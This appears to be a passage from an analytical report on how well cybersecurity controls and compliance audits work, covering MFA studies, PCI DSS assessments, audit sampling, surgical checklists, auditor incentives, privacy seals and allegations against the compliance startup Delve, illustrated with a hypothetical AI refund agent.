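Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. More than 99.99% of the accounts with MFA stayed secure during the investigation. Woods and Seymour report that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Meyer and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells the product, but a Google study also found large effects. Confirmation on a device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted ones.

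In Marsh McLennan's 2023 data, MFA scored only 1.44, which means that firms with it had about 31% fewer events, far less than 99%. Woods and Seymour describe MFA as the weakest of eleven controls, but that is too harsh, because the other ten were the highest-scoring questions in a much longer questionnaire.

The score of 1.44 is for firms that answered yes to all three MFA questions. Requiring MFA for remote logins scored 1.25 by itself. Requiring it for administrator accounts scored 0.85, and requiring it for the most sensitive data scored 0.84. Taken literally, a score below 1 means that firms with the protection had more events than firms without it. Marsh McLennan interprets these two scores as no discernible effect, which it attributes to partial rollout.

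Rolling out MFA to 90% of accounts may protect a firm nearly as well as a full rollout or hardly at all, depending on how attackers behave. Suppose a firm has 500 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of takeover in a year. The chance that it loses at least one is about 39%. If MFA blocks 99% of takeovers on every account, the chance falls to 0.5%. If the firm leaves out 50 accounts, the chance is about 5%, which is still a great improvement over having no MFA. But if attackers look for those 50 accounts and concentrate all their effort there, the chance goes back to about 39%.

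Woods and Seymour offer two other explanations. Marsh McLennan's clients may be larger firms whose attackers have the resources to get around MFA, for instance by taking over an employee's phone number. Comparing one control at a time can also mislead. In another study, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it, although MFA does nothing to help a firm recover its files. The firms with MFA were probably better prepared overall. But that would make MFA look more effective than it is, which makes its weaker result among Marsh McLennan's clients harder to explain.

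Much of the gap may come from what each study counted. Meyer and colleagues counted stolen accounts, whereas an insurer counts every kind of cyber event. If stolen logins caused 31% of events, an MFA system that blocked 99% of those would reduce all events by about 31% and score 1.44, even with a perfect rollout. A control can work very well against one cause of harm and still barely reduce the total. For example, MFA on employees' accounts would not stop a refund agent from using its own valid access to pay the wrong shopper.

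### What changed by 2025

The top four controls in Marsh McLennan's updated ranking, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), are hardening, endpoint detection and response (software that checks computers for malicious activity), logging and monitoring, and staff training. Planning and rehearsing the response to an attack came fifth, and firms that held regular drills were 13% less likely to have a serious event. Patching, which ranked second in Woods and Seymour's review, was outside the top five.

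Most firms now have the standard controls. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), use of endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91% in two years, and adoption of MFA is approaching 90% to 100%. An auditor therefore learns very little by asking whether a firm has MFA, because almost every firm will say yes.

It is more useful to ask how widely a control is deployed and how good it is than whether a firm has it at all. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. If that relationship were causal, a firm that expanded coverage from a quarter of its machines to all of them would expect about 27% fewer breaches. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA had a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than firms with ordinary MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity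 signals* (2025) reports that realistic, up-to-date training content mattered more than the number of sessions. This is a problem for compliance because an auditor can count sessions much more easily than judge their quality.

### Would requiring the controls help?

Woods and Seymour conclude that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, and they would prefer that governments help firms implement controls well. For example, they argue that requiring firms to patch every flaw within a set number of days would waste effort, because attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws. They praise the US government's public list of the flaws that attackers do exploit.

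Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. They selected studies of controls, and a study of whether MFA reduces claims does not test what happens when a government requires MFA. One of the 18 studies also gives some support to a minimum package. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used an Israeli government survey that firms had to answer. Six basic precautions reduced the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%:

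- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor authentication
- malware detection on computers and servers
- no software that its maker has stopped supporting
- encryption of data, files and email

Those percentages are a model's estimates for the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenues, sell online and use cloud services. They are not averages for all firms. An "incident" includes attacks the firm repelled, and only about a tenth of firms with an incident reported any harm.

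In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents, partly because attacks prompt firms to buy security. To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects incidents only by changing how many precautions a firm takes. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented a government security directive from 2017, at least two years before the incidents in the survey. This limited the analysis to the 993 firms that knew of the directive.

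The firms that had fully implemented the directive used 15.8 of 20 listed precautions on average, and 42% of them had handled an incident. The others used 14.7 on average, and 49% had handled one. Dividing the seven-point difference by 1.1 precautions gives a crude estimate that each extra precaution reduces the share of firms handling an incident by roughly six percentage points. The full model also adjusts for size, industry and other factors that attract attackers.

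The method fails if firms that implement directives are safer for other reasons. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and a vigilant firm presumably also configures its tools better and reacts faster. In the calculation, all of that counts as an effect of the number of precautions. A firm that adopted the same six measures only because a customer demanded them would probably gain less than the estimate suggests, though it could still gain a good deal. Since Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual precautions, their result supports a package such as Cyber Essentials more than a rule about any single tool.

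### Encryption as a way out of a legal duty

American state laws offer a closer test of what happens when firms adopt a control for legal reasons. Many states require organizations to notify people whose data they have lost, and some waive this requirement if the data were encrypted (unreadable without a key). Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. The share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% to 52% after states passed laws with a blanket exemption for encrypted data, but only from 50% to 54% in states whose laws had no such exemption.

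Encryption did not reduce publicized losses of data. About 1.9% of hospitals had such a loss in a given year, and hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one, after adjusting for size, finances and computer systems. Miller and Tucker also used the exemptions as an instrument to isolate hospitals that adopted encryption because of the law, and found an increase of 1.5 points. The extra losses involved fraud by insiders and, less consistently, missing equipment.

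Miller and Tucker suggest that encryption made people careless, much as some drivers may take more risks when they wear a seat belt. They call this speculation, and they had no data on how people behaved. In their best example, a nurse's stolen laptop held encrypted records on 28,400 patients, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

Hospitals that bought encryption for the legal exemption may have installed it less thoroughly than hospitals that wanted to protect patients. Miller and Tucker also raise this possibility, which fits at least as well as carelessness. The survey recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that encrypted one database counted the same as one that encrypted everything. Encryption also could not stop insiders, who can already read the data. But poor installation explains only why encryption failed to help, not why losses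 rose, which carelessness could explain.

The 1.5-point effect is hard to believe because it implies that encryption more than doubled the risk. With about half of the hospitals using encryption, the yearly risk would be about 2.65% with it and 1.15% without it. The study also counts losses that became public even if the thief got nothing readable, so total harm could have fallen while the count rose. The safer conclusion is that a legal reward for having a control got hospitals to buy it, with no sign that they lost data less often.

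### Symbolic adoption

In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out a general theory that can explain why an organization would buy a control and get little from it. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the theory as saying that organizations take up the practices that regulators, customers and peers expect of them because doing so makes them look legitimate. Following a practice in earnest is costly and disruptive, so some organizations adopt it symbolically, for the approval it brings, and keep it separate from their daily work. Substantive adopters build the practice into that work.

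Angst and colleagues tried to distinguish hospitals that used security technologies seriously from those that didn't. They studied more than 5,000 American hospitals, with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and measured investment in security by counting how many of ten technologies each hospital had, from firewalls to iris scanners. Nobody had recorded how seriously the hospitals used them, so the researchers fitted a growth mixture model. In this kind of model, the hospitals belong to two hidden groups, each with its own curve of breach risk over time. Fitting the model means finding the pair of curves that best matches the data, and it gives each hospital a probability of belonging to each group.

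The risk stayed roughly flat after 2006 in one group of hospitals and climbed steeply in the other, which Angst and colleagues labeled symbolic adopters. These hospitals tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, religious and slower to take up new technology, and to belong to smaller chains. Most of this matched what the theory predicted, but the researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters and found the opposite.

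More security technology did not reduce breaches in either group:

| Group | Hospitals with more technology at the start (2005) | Change in that relationship over time |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Higher breach risk | No significant change |
| Symbolic | No significant difference | Breach risk grew faster |

The article's introduction states that security investments prevented breaches at substantive adopters, but these estimates do not support that. At most, they show that security technology was associated with a worsening breach record in one group and not in the other. Angst and colleagues suggest that well-publicized security may attract hackers. Hospitals with better detection tools may also have noticed more of the breaches they had.

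The greater weakness is circular reasoning. The model formed the groups from the breach records, so the finding that "symbolic" hospitals had more breaches in later years largely follows from how the groups were formed. Nobody observed whether their staff ignored the technology. The link to age, size and ownership is independent evidence that the groups differ, but old, small hospitals may also have had less money or outdated computers.

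The "symbolic" group was probably also tiny. Its estimated breach risk in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, yet only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If the model's predictions match that rate, the group included at most about 5% of hospitals. The "symbolic" label was meant to describe a common way of running an organization, but it may only describe a few hospitals with bad luck or repeated breaches.

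The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches adds to the doubt. When a hospital chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the chain, so the 938 breaches are not separate events. A single breach at a large chain in 2006 would be recorded as an early breach at dozens of hospitals. The model might then place all those hospitals in the flatter group, which could partly explain why hospitals in large chains looked "substantive".

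Symbolic adoption remains a plausible explanation for the encryption results and for MFA's modest score. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how many accounts, machines or refunds a control actually covers, and then track losses. Kwon and Johnson's hospital results favored requiring certificates from disorganized suppliers. But if those suppliers are also the most likely to adopt controls for show, the requirement will help only where someone checks that the controls are in daily use.

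## How audit evidence comes apart from working controls

Assessors usually check whether a control is in daily use by looking at evidence such as a settings page, a signed policy or a sample of records. Evidence drift is a growing gap between what this evidence describes and what the controls do. This can happen even when a company's documents are accurate and the assessor reads them properly, because the control may have stopped working or never covered the system that fails.

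### The audit covers the wrong systems

Every assessment has a scope, the set of systems that the assessor examines, but attacks and accidents can start outside it. In late 2007 intruders entered Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, through a web form on its corporate network. They were already inside when an assessor validated the company as compliant with PCI DSS in April 2008. In January 2009 Heartland disclosed that intruders had stolen card data from its payment network, and prosecutors later put the total at about 130 million card numbers. An assessor who concentrates on the payment network can easily miss a web form elsewhere.

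Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Compliance Cautions* that version 3.2 of PCI DSS required safeguards only in the part of the network that holds card data. A company with no security anywhere else could pass an audit, and an attacker could then enter through a neglected server. They expected such attacks to be rare, because each requires several weaknesses at once, but very damaging.

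Companies also draw the boundary wrongly by accident. Verizon's PCI assessors regularly found that a company had listed the virtual server that processes payments but forgotten the hypervisor, the software that runs and can control that server, according to Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report*. Lists of systems also go out of date. In Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, only 72.3% of organizations fully met the requirement to keep an inventory of the systems in scope, down from 82.9% a year earlier.

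An audit of the refund agent might cover the payment software and the customer database but not the tool staff use to edit the agent's instructions. An employee could use that tool to make the agent accept any claim of a lost parcel without changing anything the auditor examined.

### Old evidence for a current certificate

Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and it suffered a data breach that November, according to Stevens and colleagues. Thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards.

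A 2014 staff report for the US Senate's Commerce Committee found that the attackers got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and that Target apparently failed to act on several automatic warnings from its security software. The software was installed and working, so an auditor who asked in November whether Target had it would have received the same satisfactory answer as in September. Failure to act on the warnings is a better explanation than the one the dates suggest, that good controls decayed within weeks.

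Verizon's interim assessments, which take place some months before the annual one, provide more direct evidence that companies let controls lapse. Verizon's 2015 report found that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

"Fully compliant" is a demanding test, though. In 2014 only 20% of companies met every requirement at the interim stage, but the average company met 93.7% of them. Some of the lapses were probably trivial, and some may have already existed when the company last passed. A company with one badly configured server in a hundred can pass one year and fail the next, depending on which servers the assessor picks.

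The yearly rates vary too much to show a trend. Full compliance rose from 27.9% of organizations in 2019 to 43.4% in 2020, according to Verizon (2022), before the fall that Park and Hastings describe. Their figures for 2022 and 2023, 32.4% and 14.3%, match 11 of 34 organizations and 9 of 63, and the results for individual requirements are consistent with those totals. If those were the sample sizes, one company more or less would have changed the 2022 figure by about three percentage points. The safest conclusion is that in most years, more than half of the companies Verizon assessed had let at least one requirement lapse.

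In 2023 the weakest area was security testing, where 47.6% of organizations met every requirement. For logging and monitoring the figure was 60.3%, and for encrypting card data in transit it was 90.5%. A company can largely leave encryption alone after setting it up, but someone has to keep running the tests and reading the logs. Verizon calls installing a control and never testing it again "fire and forget".

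A SOC 2 Type II report is better in this respect because it covers a period, but its evidence still ages. If the refund company's report covers January to December and a shop reads it the following October, the most recent evidence in it is over nine months old.

### What a clean sample proves

Auditors can rarely check every event, so they check some and generalize. Suppose the refund agent issues 6,000 refunds above $200 in a year. The auditor draws 25 at random and finds a supervisor's approval for each one.

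If a fraction p of all large refunds lacks approval, the chance that n random refunds all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 25, p is about 11.3%. At that level of confidence, the clean sample supports only the claim that at most about 11.3% of large refunds went out without approval. At that limit, about 680 of the 6,000 refunds would have lacked approval. For larger samples, p is approximately 3 ÷ n.

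| Clean samples | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of a clean sample if 1% of events fail |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | above 11.3% | 78% |
| 60 | above 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | above 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | almost zero |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | almost zero |

Whether 11% is good enough depends on the harm. Suppose the agent also opens a million customer accounts a year, and that one time in 10,000 it opens the wrong person's. That makes 100 privacy violations a year, yet a sample of 25 would miss all of them 99.75% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 30,000, which would take 1,000 hours to check at two minutes each.

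An auditor needs far fewer samples to test a limit written into the payment software, because ordinary code treats every refund the same way until someone changes it. The auditor can attempt one $201 refund without approval, confirm that the software rejects it, and then check the record of changes for the rest of the year. The sampling arithmetic still applies fully to anything the model decides, such as whether a shopper's story is believable, because the model may handle two similar messages differently.

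The 11% limit also depends on random sampling. It does not hold if the company picks the 25 examples or the auditor takes them all from one quiet week. An auditor also cannot sample a refund that is missing from the list, which is a risk when the agent's log has gaps.

The other assumption is that the failure rate stays the same throughout the audit period and afterwards. A change of model or prompt breaks it. Suppose the old model never bypassed approval, but the company switches to a new one on October 1 and 10% of large refunds then go out unapproved. The failure rate for the whole year is 2.5%, and a random sample of 25 large refunds would include no unapproved ones 53% of the time. A shop that relies on such a sample when it signs up in January faces a failure rate of 10%.

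Frequent updates make very low failure rates almost impossible to demonstrate from the agent's normal work. At a million account openings a year, the agent takes 11 days to handle 30,000. If the company edits the prompt every week, the count restarts with each edit, so even checking every opening covers only about 19,000, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 6,400. The company could collect more data by replaying old cases through each new version, but shoppers may find new ways to confuse the agent that those cases don't contain.

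Some certification schemes deal with change by tying each certificate to one version of a product. In Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, a certificate is valid only for a fixed configuration (Janovsky, Jancar et al., *sec-certs*, 2023). Small changes go into a maintenance report, and larger ones require a new certification, which can take months or years. An AI company that updates its model every few weeks could not follow this process.

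### The record of a check and the check itself

Surgery offers a large test of whether records of a safety practice are evidence that people follow it. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist is intended to help operating teams prevent errors such as operating on the wrong patient. *Surgical checklists* cites early results in which deaths after major surgery fell by 47% and complications by 36%.

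The Canadian province of Ontario then made hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly all operations. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the comparison covered 109,341 patients before adoption and 106,360 after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

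In the best-known criticism, an editorial published alongside the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the result was disappointing most likely because many teams had not really used the checklist, whatever the hospitals reported. Three months is also a short time to change how surgical teams work, and Ontario did not require the training that had accompanied the checklist in some of the successful trials.

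The study found no significant fall in deaths, but it also did not rule out a worthwhile one. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which conflicts with a 47% reduction but allows a smaller one. With roughly 750 deaths expected in three months, a 20% reduction would save about 150 lives.

Leape's explanation fits what observers have seen elsewhere. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers into ten hospitals that reported using checklists as standard practice. They found suboptimal compliance across 854 observations. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, write that hospitals often fail to use the checklist regularly or properly, which probably limits its benefit. So reported use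 near 100% was poor evidence that teams were doing the checks, and Ontario's hospitals had a strong incentive to record the checklist as done because they had to report publicly.

If 40 refund requests arrive before lunch, a supervisor may click "approve" on each one within two seconds. The log will show a human approval for every refund above $200, and all 25 approvals the auditor samples will pass. The auditor would learn more by measuring the time between each request and its approval, or by planting ten obviously fraudulent requests and counting how many the supervisor rejects.

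### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

Audit evidence can be complete, current and genuine and still miss a danger that the standard never mentions. Stevens and colleagues tried to count such omissions in three American standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, PCI DSS, and part of the security rules for the electric grid. Six researchers read the standards line by line, imagining an organization that did exactly what each line required and nothing more. They found 148 problems: 81 in the tax rules, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in the grid rules.

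Many were plain gaps:

- The tax rules did not require technicians to check a backup for signs of tampering before restoring it, so they could reinstall the attacker's software along with the data.
- PCI DSS set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in a penetration test (a simulated attack), and did not specify who should fix them.
- PCI DSS protected card numbers but not the details that someone could use to reset a password, such as an email address or date of birth. A refund agent that read those details out to a stranger could help the stranger take over a shopper's account.
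- The grid rules required only 90 days of event logs, although skilled intruders can stay hidden for years.

In at least one case the standard made security worse. The tax rules required staff to change passwords regularly, which encourages people to write the new password down near the computer.

Four practitioners who had worked with the standards assessed 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. This is reasonable support, but the confirmation rate may not hold for all 148, because the researchers gave the practitioners the most serious problems first. The results varied by standard. The PCI expert confirmed 18 of 20, while the grid expert confirmed 1 of 9, partly because other grid rules that the researchers had not examined fill some of the gaps. Nobody measured whether any of the problems had led to a breach.

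Organizations often do more than a standard requires. New York City's cyber agency rejected one of the findings because it encrypts whole tax records, which the standard did not require. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied organizations that add their own measures to fill gaps in the standards. A customer who sees only the certificate cannot distinguish these organizations from ones that do only the minimum the standard requires.

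A broad standard may also leave out basic protections that a narrow one requires. In DSIT's sample of 53 organizations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they knew they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. Because the sample is small, the margin of error puts the share between about 29% and 55%. The true share with gaps may be higher because organizations that had never compared themselves with Cyber Essentials could not have known whether they fell short.

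### Preparing for the test

People tend to work on what they know an assessor will check. Stevens and colleagues report that many organizations do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. A PCI assessor told them that companies typically assign one or two people to prepare full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Their grid expert said that power companies often prepare for a year.

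The rules can even reward a company for doing less. If a company had automated monitoring for wireless devices, PCI DSS required extra checks on it, so a company that feared failing those checks could drop the monitoring and pass. In the power industry, the regulator fines companies for violations they report themselves, which the grid expert thought discouraged them from looking for weaknesses.

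Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how little an online merchant must fix to pass a PCI security scan. Most online merchants are too small to need an on-site PCI audit, so they rely on a questionnaire and a scanning service that probes their website from outside. The researchers built a realistic online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six commercial services, fixed only what each service required, and repeated the process until the shop passed.

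The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and passed the shop with 7 remaining. The worst found 7 and passed it with 25 remaining. All six services passed the shop while it still sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None found either of the two flaws that let an attacker manipulate the shop's database by typing commands into a login form, even though each service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

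All six services detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the official scanning guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two required the researchers to fix it. The six are a small sample, two were not on the council's approved list, and two of the others shared the same scanning technology. Even so, a merchant that wanted an easy pass could have found a lenient service without much searching.

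One service also wrongly reported a database flaw in the shop's currency selector. The researchers rewrote that harmless code to get the certificate, while the real database flaws in the login forms remained.

The researchers then ran 17 gentler tests on 1,203 real websites that take card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail their compliance scans. That figure makes the sites look less secure than they were. The most common of these flaws, found at 63% of sites, was a missing check on whether code loaded from other companies had been altered. Flaws that the researchers rated as highly severe affected at most 28% of sites, and no site had left its database open with a default password. The researchers also assumed, without checking, that the sites had passed their scans. Some may have had no valid certificate, in which case the banks that let them trade would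 be at fault.

A team that runs a refund agent could prepare for its audit in a similar way. If the auditor counts refunds above $200 that lack approval, an engineer might let the agent split a $380 refund into two payments of $190 so that shoppers don't have to wait for approval. The count would fall to zero, but nobody would review large refunds anymore.

### What continuous checks can fix

Defenders of audits reply that certificates never promised continuous protection, and that a customer who treats one as a guarantee has misread it. PCI SSC's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018), an interview published by the council that writes PCI DSS, describes compliance as a measure of continued success in protecting data and never the end goal. Verizon calls an assessment a "snapshot" of the systems the assessor selected.

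PCI DSS requires companies to keep every applicable control in place all year, but the assessment establishes only that the selected controls were in place when the assessor checked them. This is a problem for the shop that hires the refund company, because the shop needs the refund limit to work on the day a fraudster writes in.

A more practical response is to check controls more often. In continuous control monitoring, software reads the settings and records of live systems every day or every minute and alerts someone when a control is missing. Suppose an engineer removes the $200 limit on a random day. A yearly audit would find the change after six months on average, when about 3,000 large refunds would have gone out unchecked. A daily automated check would find it after half a day on average, when about eight would have gone out.

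Stevens and colleagues found that such a check closed one of the gaps they had identified. The tax rules required a list of authorized devices but did not require anyone to compare it with the devices on the network. New York City's cyber agency had a tool that alerted its security staff whenever a new device joined. Marsh McLennan's insurance data, though limited, also support automation, since the top-ranked control was software that reapplies a firm's chosen settings.

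Continuous checks help with some routes of evidence drift much more than others:

| Route | What continuous checks do about it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The scope omits a system | Automatic discovery can find new devices and accounts | Systems that nobody has connected to the monitoring |
| Old evidence stands for the present | They cut the delay from months to hours | Alerts that nobody acts on, as at Target |
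| A sample stands for all events | They can test every refund against a fixed rule | Judgments that no fixed rule captures, such as whether a story is believable |
| A record stands for the practice | They read the live setting, so nobody needs a screenshot | Whether a supervisor thought before clicking "approve" |
| The standard omits a danger | Nothing, if the checks are copied from the standard | The whole danger |
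| People work toward the test | They make a last-minute clean-up before the audit less useful | Workarounds such as splitting refunds |

The scanning experiment is a reason not to expect too much from more frequent checks. A scanner that cannot detect a flawed login form will miss it every day of the year, so 365 clean results are no more reassuring than one. Repeating a check helps when a control works intermittently, but not when the check cannot detect the problem or when detecting it does not change the result. Four services detected the open database and still passed the shop.

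Monitoring software for the refund agent could confirm within minutes that every refund above $200 had an approval and that no one had changed the limit, and it could flag two refunds to the same shopper on the same day. Someone would still have to compare a random sample of refunds with the delivery company's records to find out whether the people the agent refunded were owed money.

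## How the auditor's incentives shape the certificate

An auditor could compare refunds with delivery records, but this takes time and may reveal problems. The refund company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Evidence can stop showing whether controls work without anyone acting dishonestly, and an auditor who would lose a client by checking closely has a reason not to check for this.

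### What the client is paying for

The refund company wants a clean report soon, because a shop won't sign a contract without one. The shop often just wants a report on file. The head of a security company complains in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) that buyers demand the report, receive it and move on. Chio has products to sell, but the complaint fits the trade in "badges" described earlier. If nobody reads the report, a strict auditor offers the client no advantage over a lax one and probably charges more.

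The main thing pulling the other way is the fear of getting caught. Suppose an audit firm earns $6,000 a year from a client that will leave after a bad report. Setting conscience aside, honesty pays only if

expected penalty for a false report > $6,000, where expected penalty = chance of discovery × size of penalty

The penalty would have to exceed $600,000 if the chance of discovery were 1%, but only $30,000 if it were 20%. Rechecking more reports can therefore replace very harsh penalties, but it doesn't help if the penalty is zero.

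Under the rules in AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), an American accounting firm in the institute's program must have its practice peer reviewed once every three years. If the firm issues 300 SOC 2 reports in that time and the reviewer examines three, a single false report has a 1% chance of being among them. If all 300 are false, any three the reviewer picks will be false. Peer review is therefore better suited to catching a firm that routinely falsifies reports than one that occasionally does so for a client, provided that the firm is enrolled and the reviewer looks beyond the paperwork. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has given peer reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work.

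### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate that is easy to get can attract the applicants who deserve it least. Economists call this adverse selection, which occurs when an offer draws disproportionately many bad risks because the party making it cannot, or does not, tell them apart from good ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested for it among websites that displayed privacy seals.

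A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy sites. To check this, Edelman needed to know how sites actually behaved, which neither visitors nor certifiers usually knew. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited and tested websites. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. A single registration at one site with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, led to 485 emails a week.

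Edelman compared about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine:

| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Share untrustworthy | Share among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

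Both certifiers charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so payment by the applicant cannot explain the difference between them. Edelman points to how they checked applicants. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, while BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles customer complaints. TRUSTe had also reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

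The evidence that TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign is stronger than the evidence that BBBOnLine's was a good one. If 2.5% of sites are untrustworthy, a random group of 287 would contain three or fewer untrustworthy ones by chance about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, but not significantly. Careful checking also made BBBOnLine slow. It had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the program to new applicants.

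TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of Edelman's study that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because he measured which sites held the seal, not whether certification changed them, and a site might improve and still be worse than average. The required changes might also have had little to do with spam or spyware, because TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't restrict software downloads or the volume of email. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors still treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

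TRUSTe's early members were more trustworthy than its later ones. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman applied later SiteAdvisor ratings to the old lists, so he could not tell whether a site's behavior had changed since it was listed. But the trend fits his explanation that respectable founding members give a seal its reputation and less reputable sites then pay to benefit from it.

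The worry with Cyber Essentials was that careful firms were more likely to volunteer, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. TRUSTe instead tended to attract less careful firms. The mix of applicants probably depends on how much a careless firm has to do to pass.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve is an American startup that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and similar documents. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023, and it went through Y Combinator, a startup investor and training program. Delve promised to use AI agents to finish in days work that usually takes weeks or months. In January 2026, Kocalar claimed more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.

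*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published anonymously in March 2026, accused the company Delve of faking compliance. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, identifies the author as a former client. According to DeepDelver, Delve had left a spreadsheet public that exposed clients' confidential audit reports. A few hundred clients then received an email about the leak that called the reports fraudulent, and employees of several client companies investigated together.

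DeepDelver's main allegations are these:

- Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and audit firms signed them with little or no checking.
- The leaked reports were nearly identical from one client to the next.
- Delve's software offered clients ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that had not taken place.
- Clients could publish a web page listing their safeguards before they had done any work, and some of the safeguards never existed.

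A later lawsuit repeats the allegations and puts the number of fabricated reports at 494 or more.

Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud by itself, because auditors and compliance software commonly use templates. A conclusion written before the client has supplied any evidence is much harder to defend, but a draft can also be a template that the auditor will correct later. A stronger test would be to check whether the final report differed from the draft when a client's evidence showed a control failing.

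The most credible passage in DeepDelver's account may be one that embarrasses the author. DeepDelver writes that their company knew Delve's standard policies described safeguards the company did not have, but adopted them anyway because it lacked the time to rewrite them and the web page helped it close deals. If so, the client shared the auditor's and the software company's interest in a quick, clean result, and the people who stood to lose were the client's own customers.

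DeepDelver says that Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid $30 an hour and left nothing for the auditors. The low price does not prove that nobody did the work, since a startup with venture capital may sell at a loss to win customers, but it gives a buyer good reason to ask who did it.

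Delve allegedly also reassured the author's company that none of its clients had ever failed an audit and that auditors had never flagged a problem with its process. But an auditor who never finds a problem either has been very lucky in its clients or isn't checking carefully. HITRUST found at least one exception in about four in ten of the SOC 2 reports it examined. If that rate is typical and the audits are independent, the chance that 20 reports in a row contain no exceptions is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

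### Denial, expulsion and lawsuits

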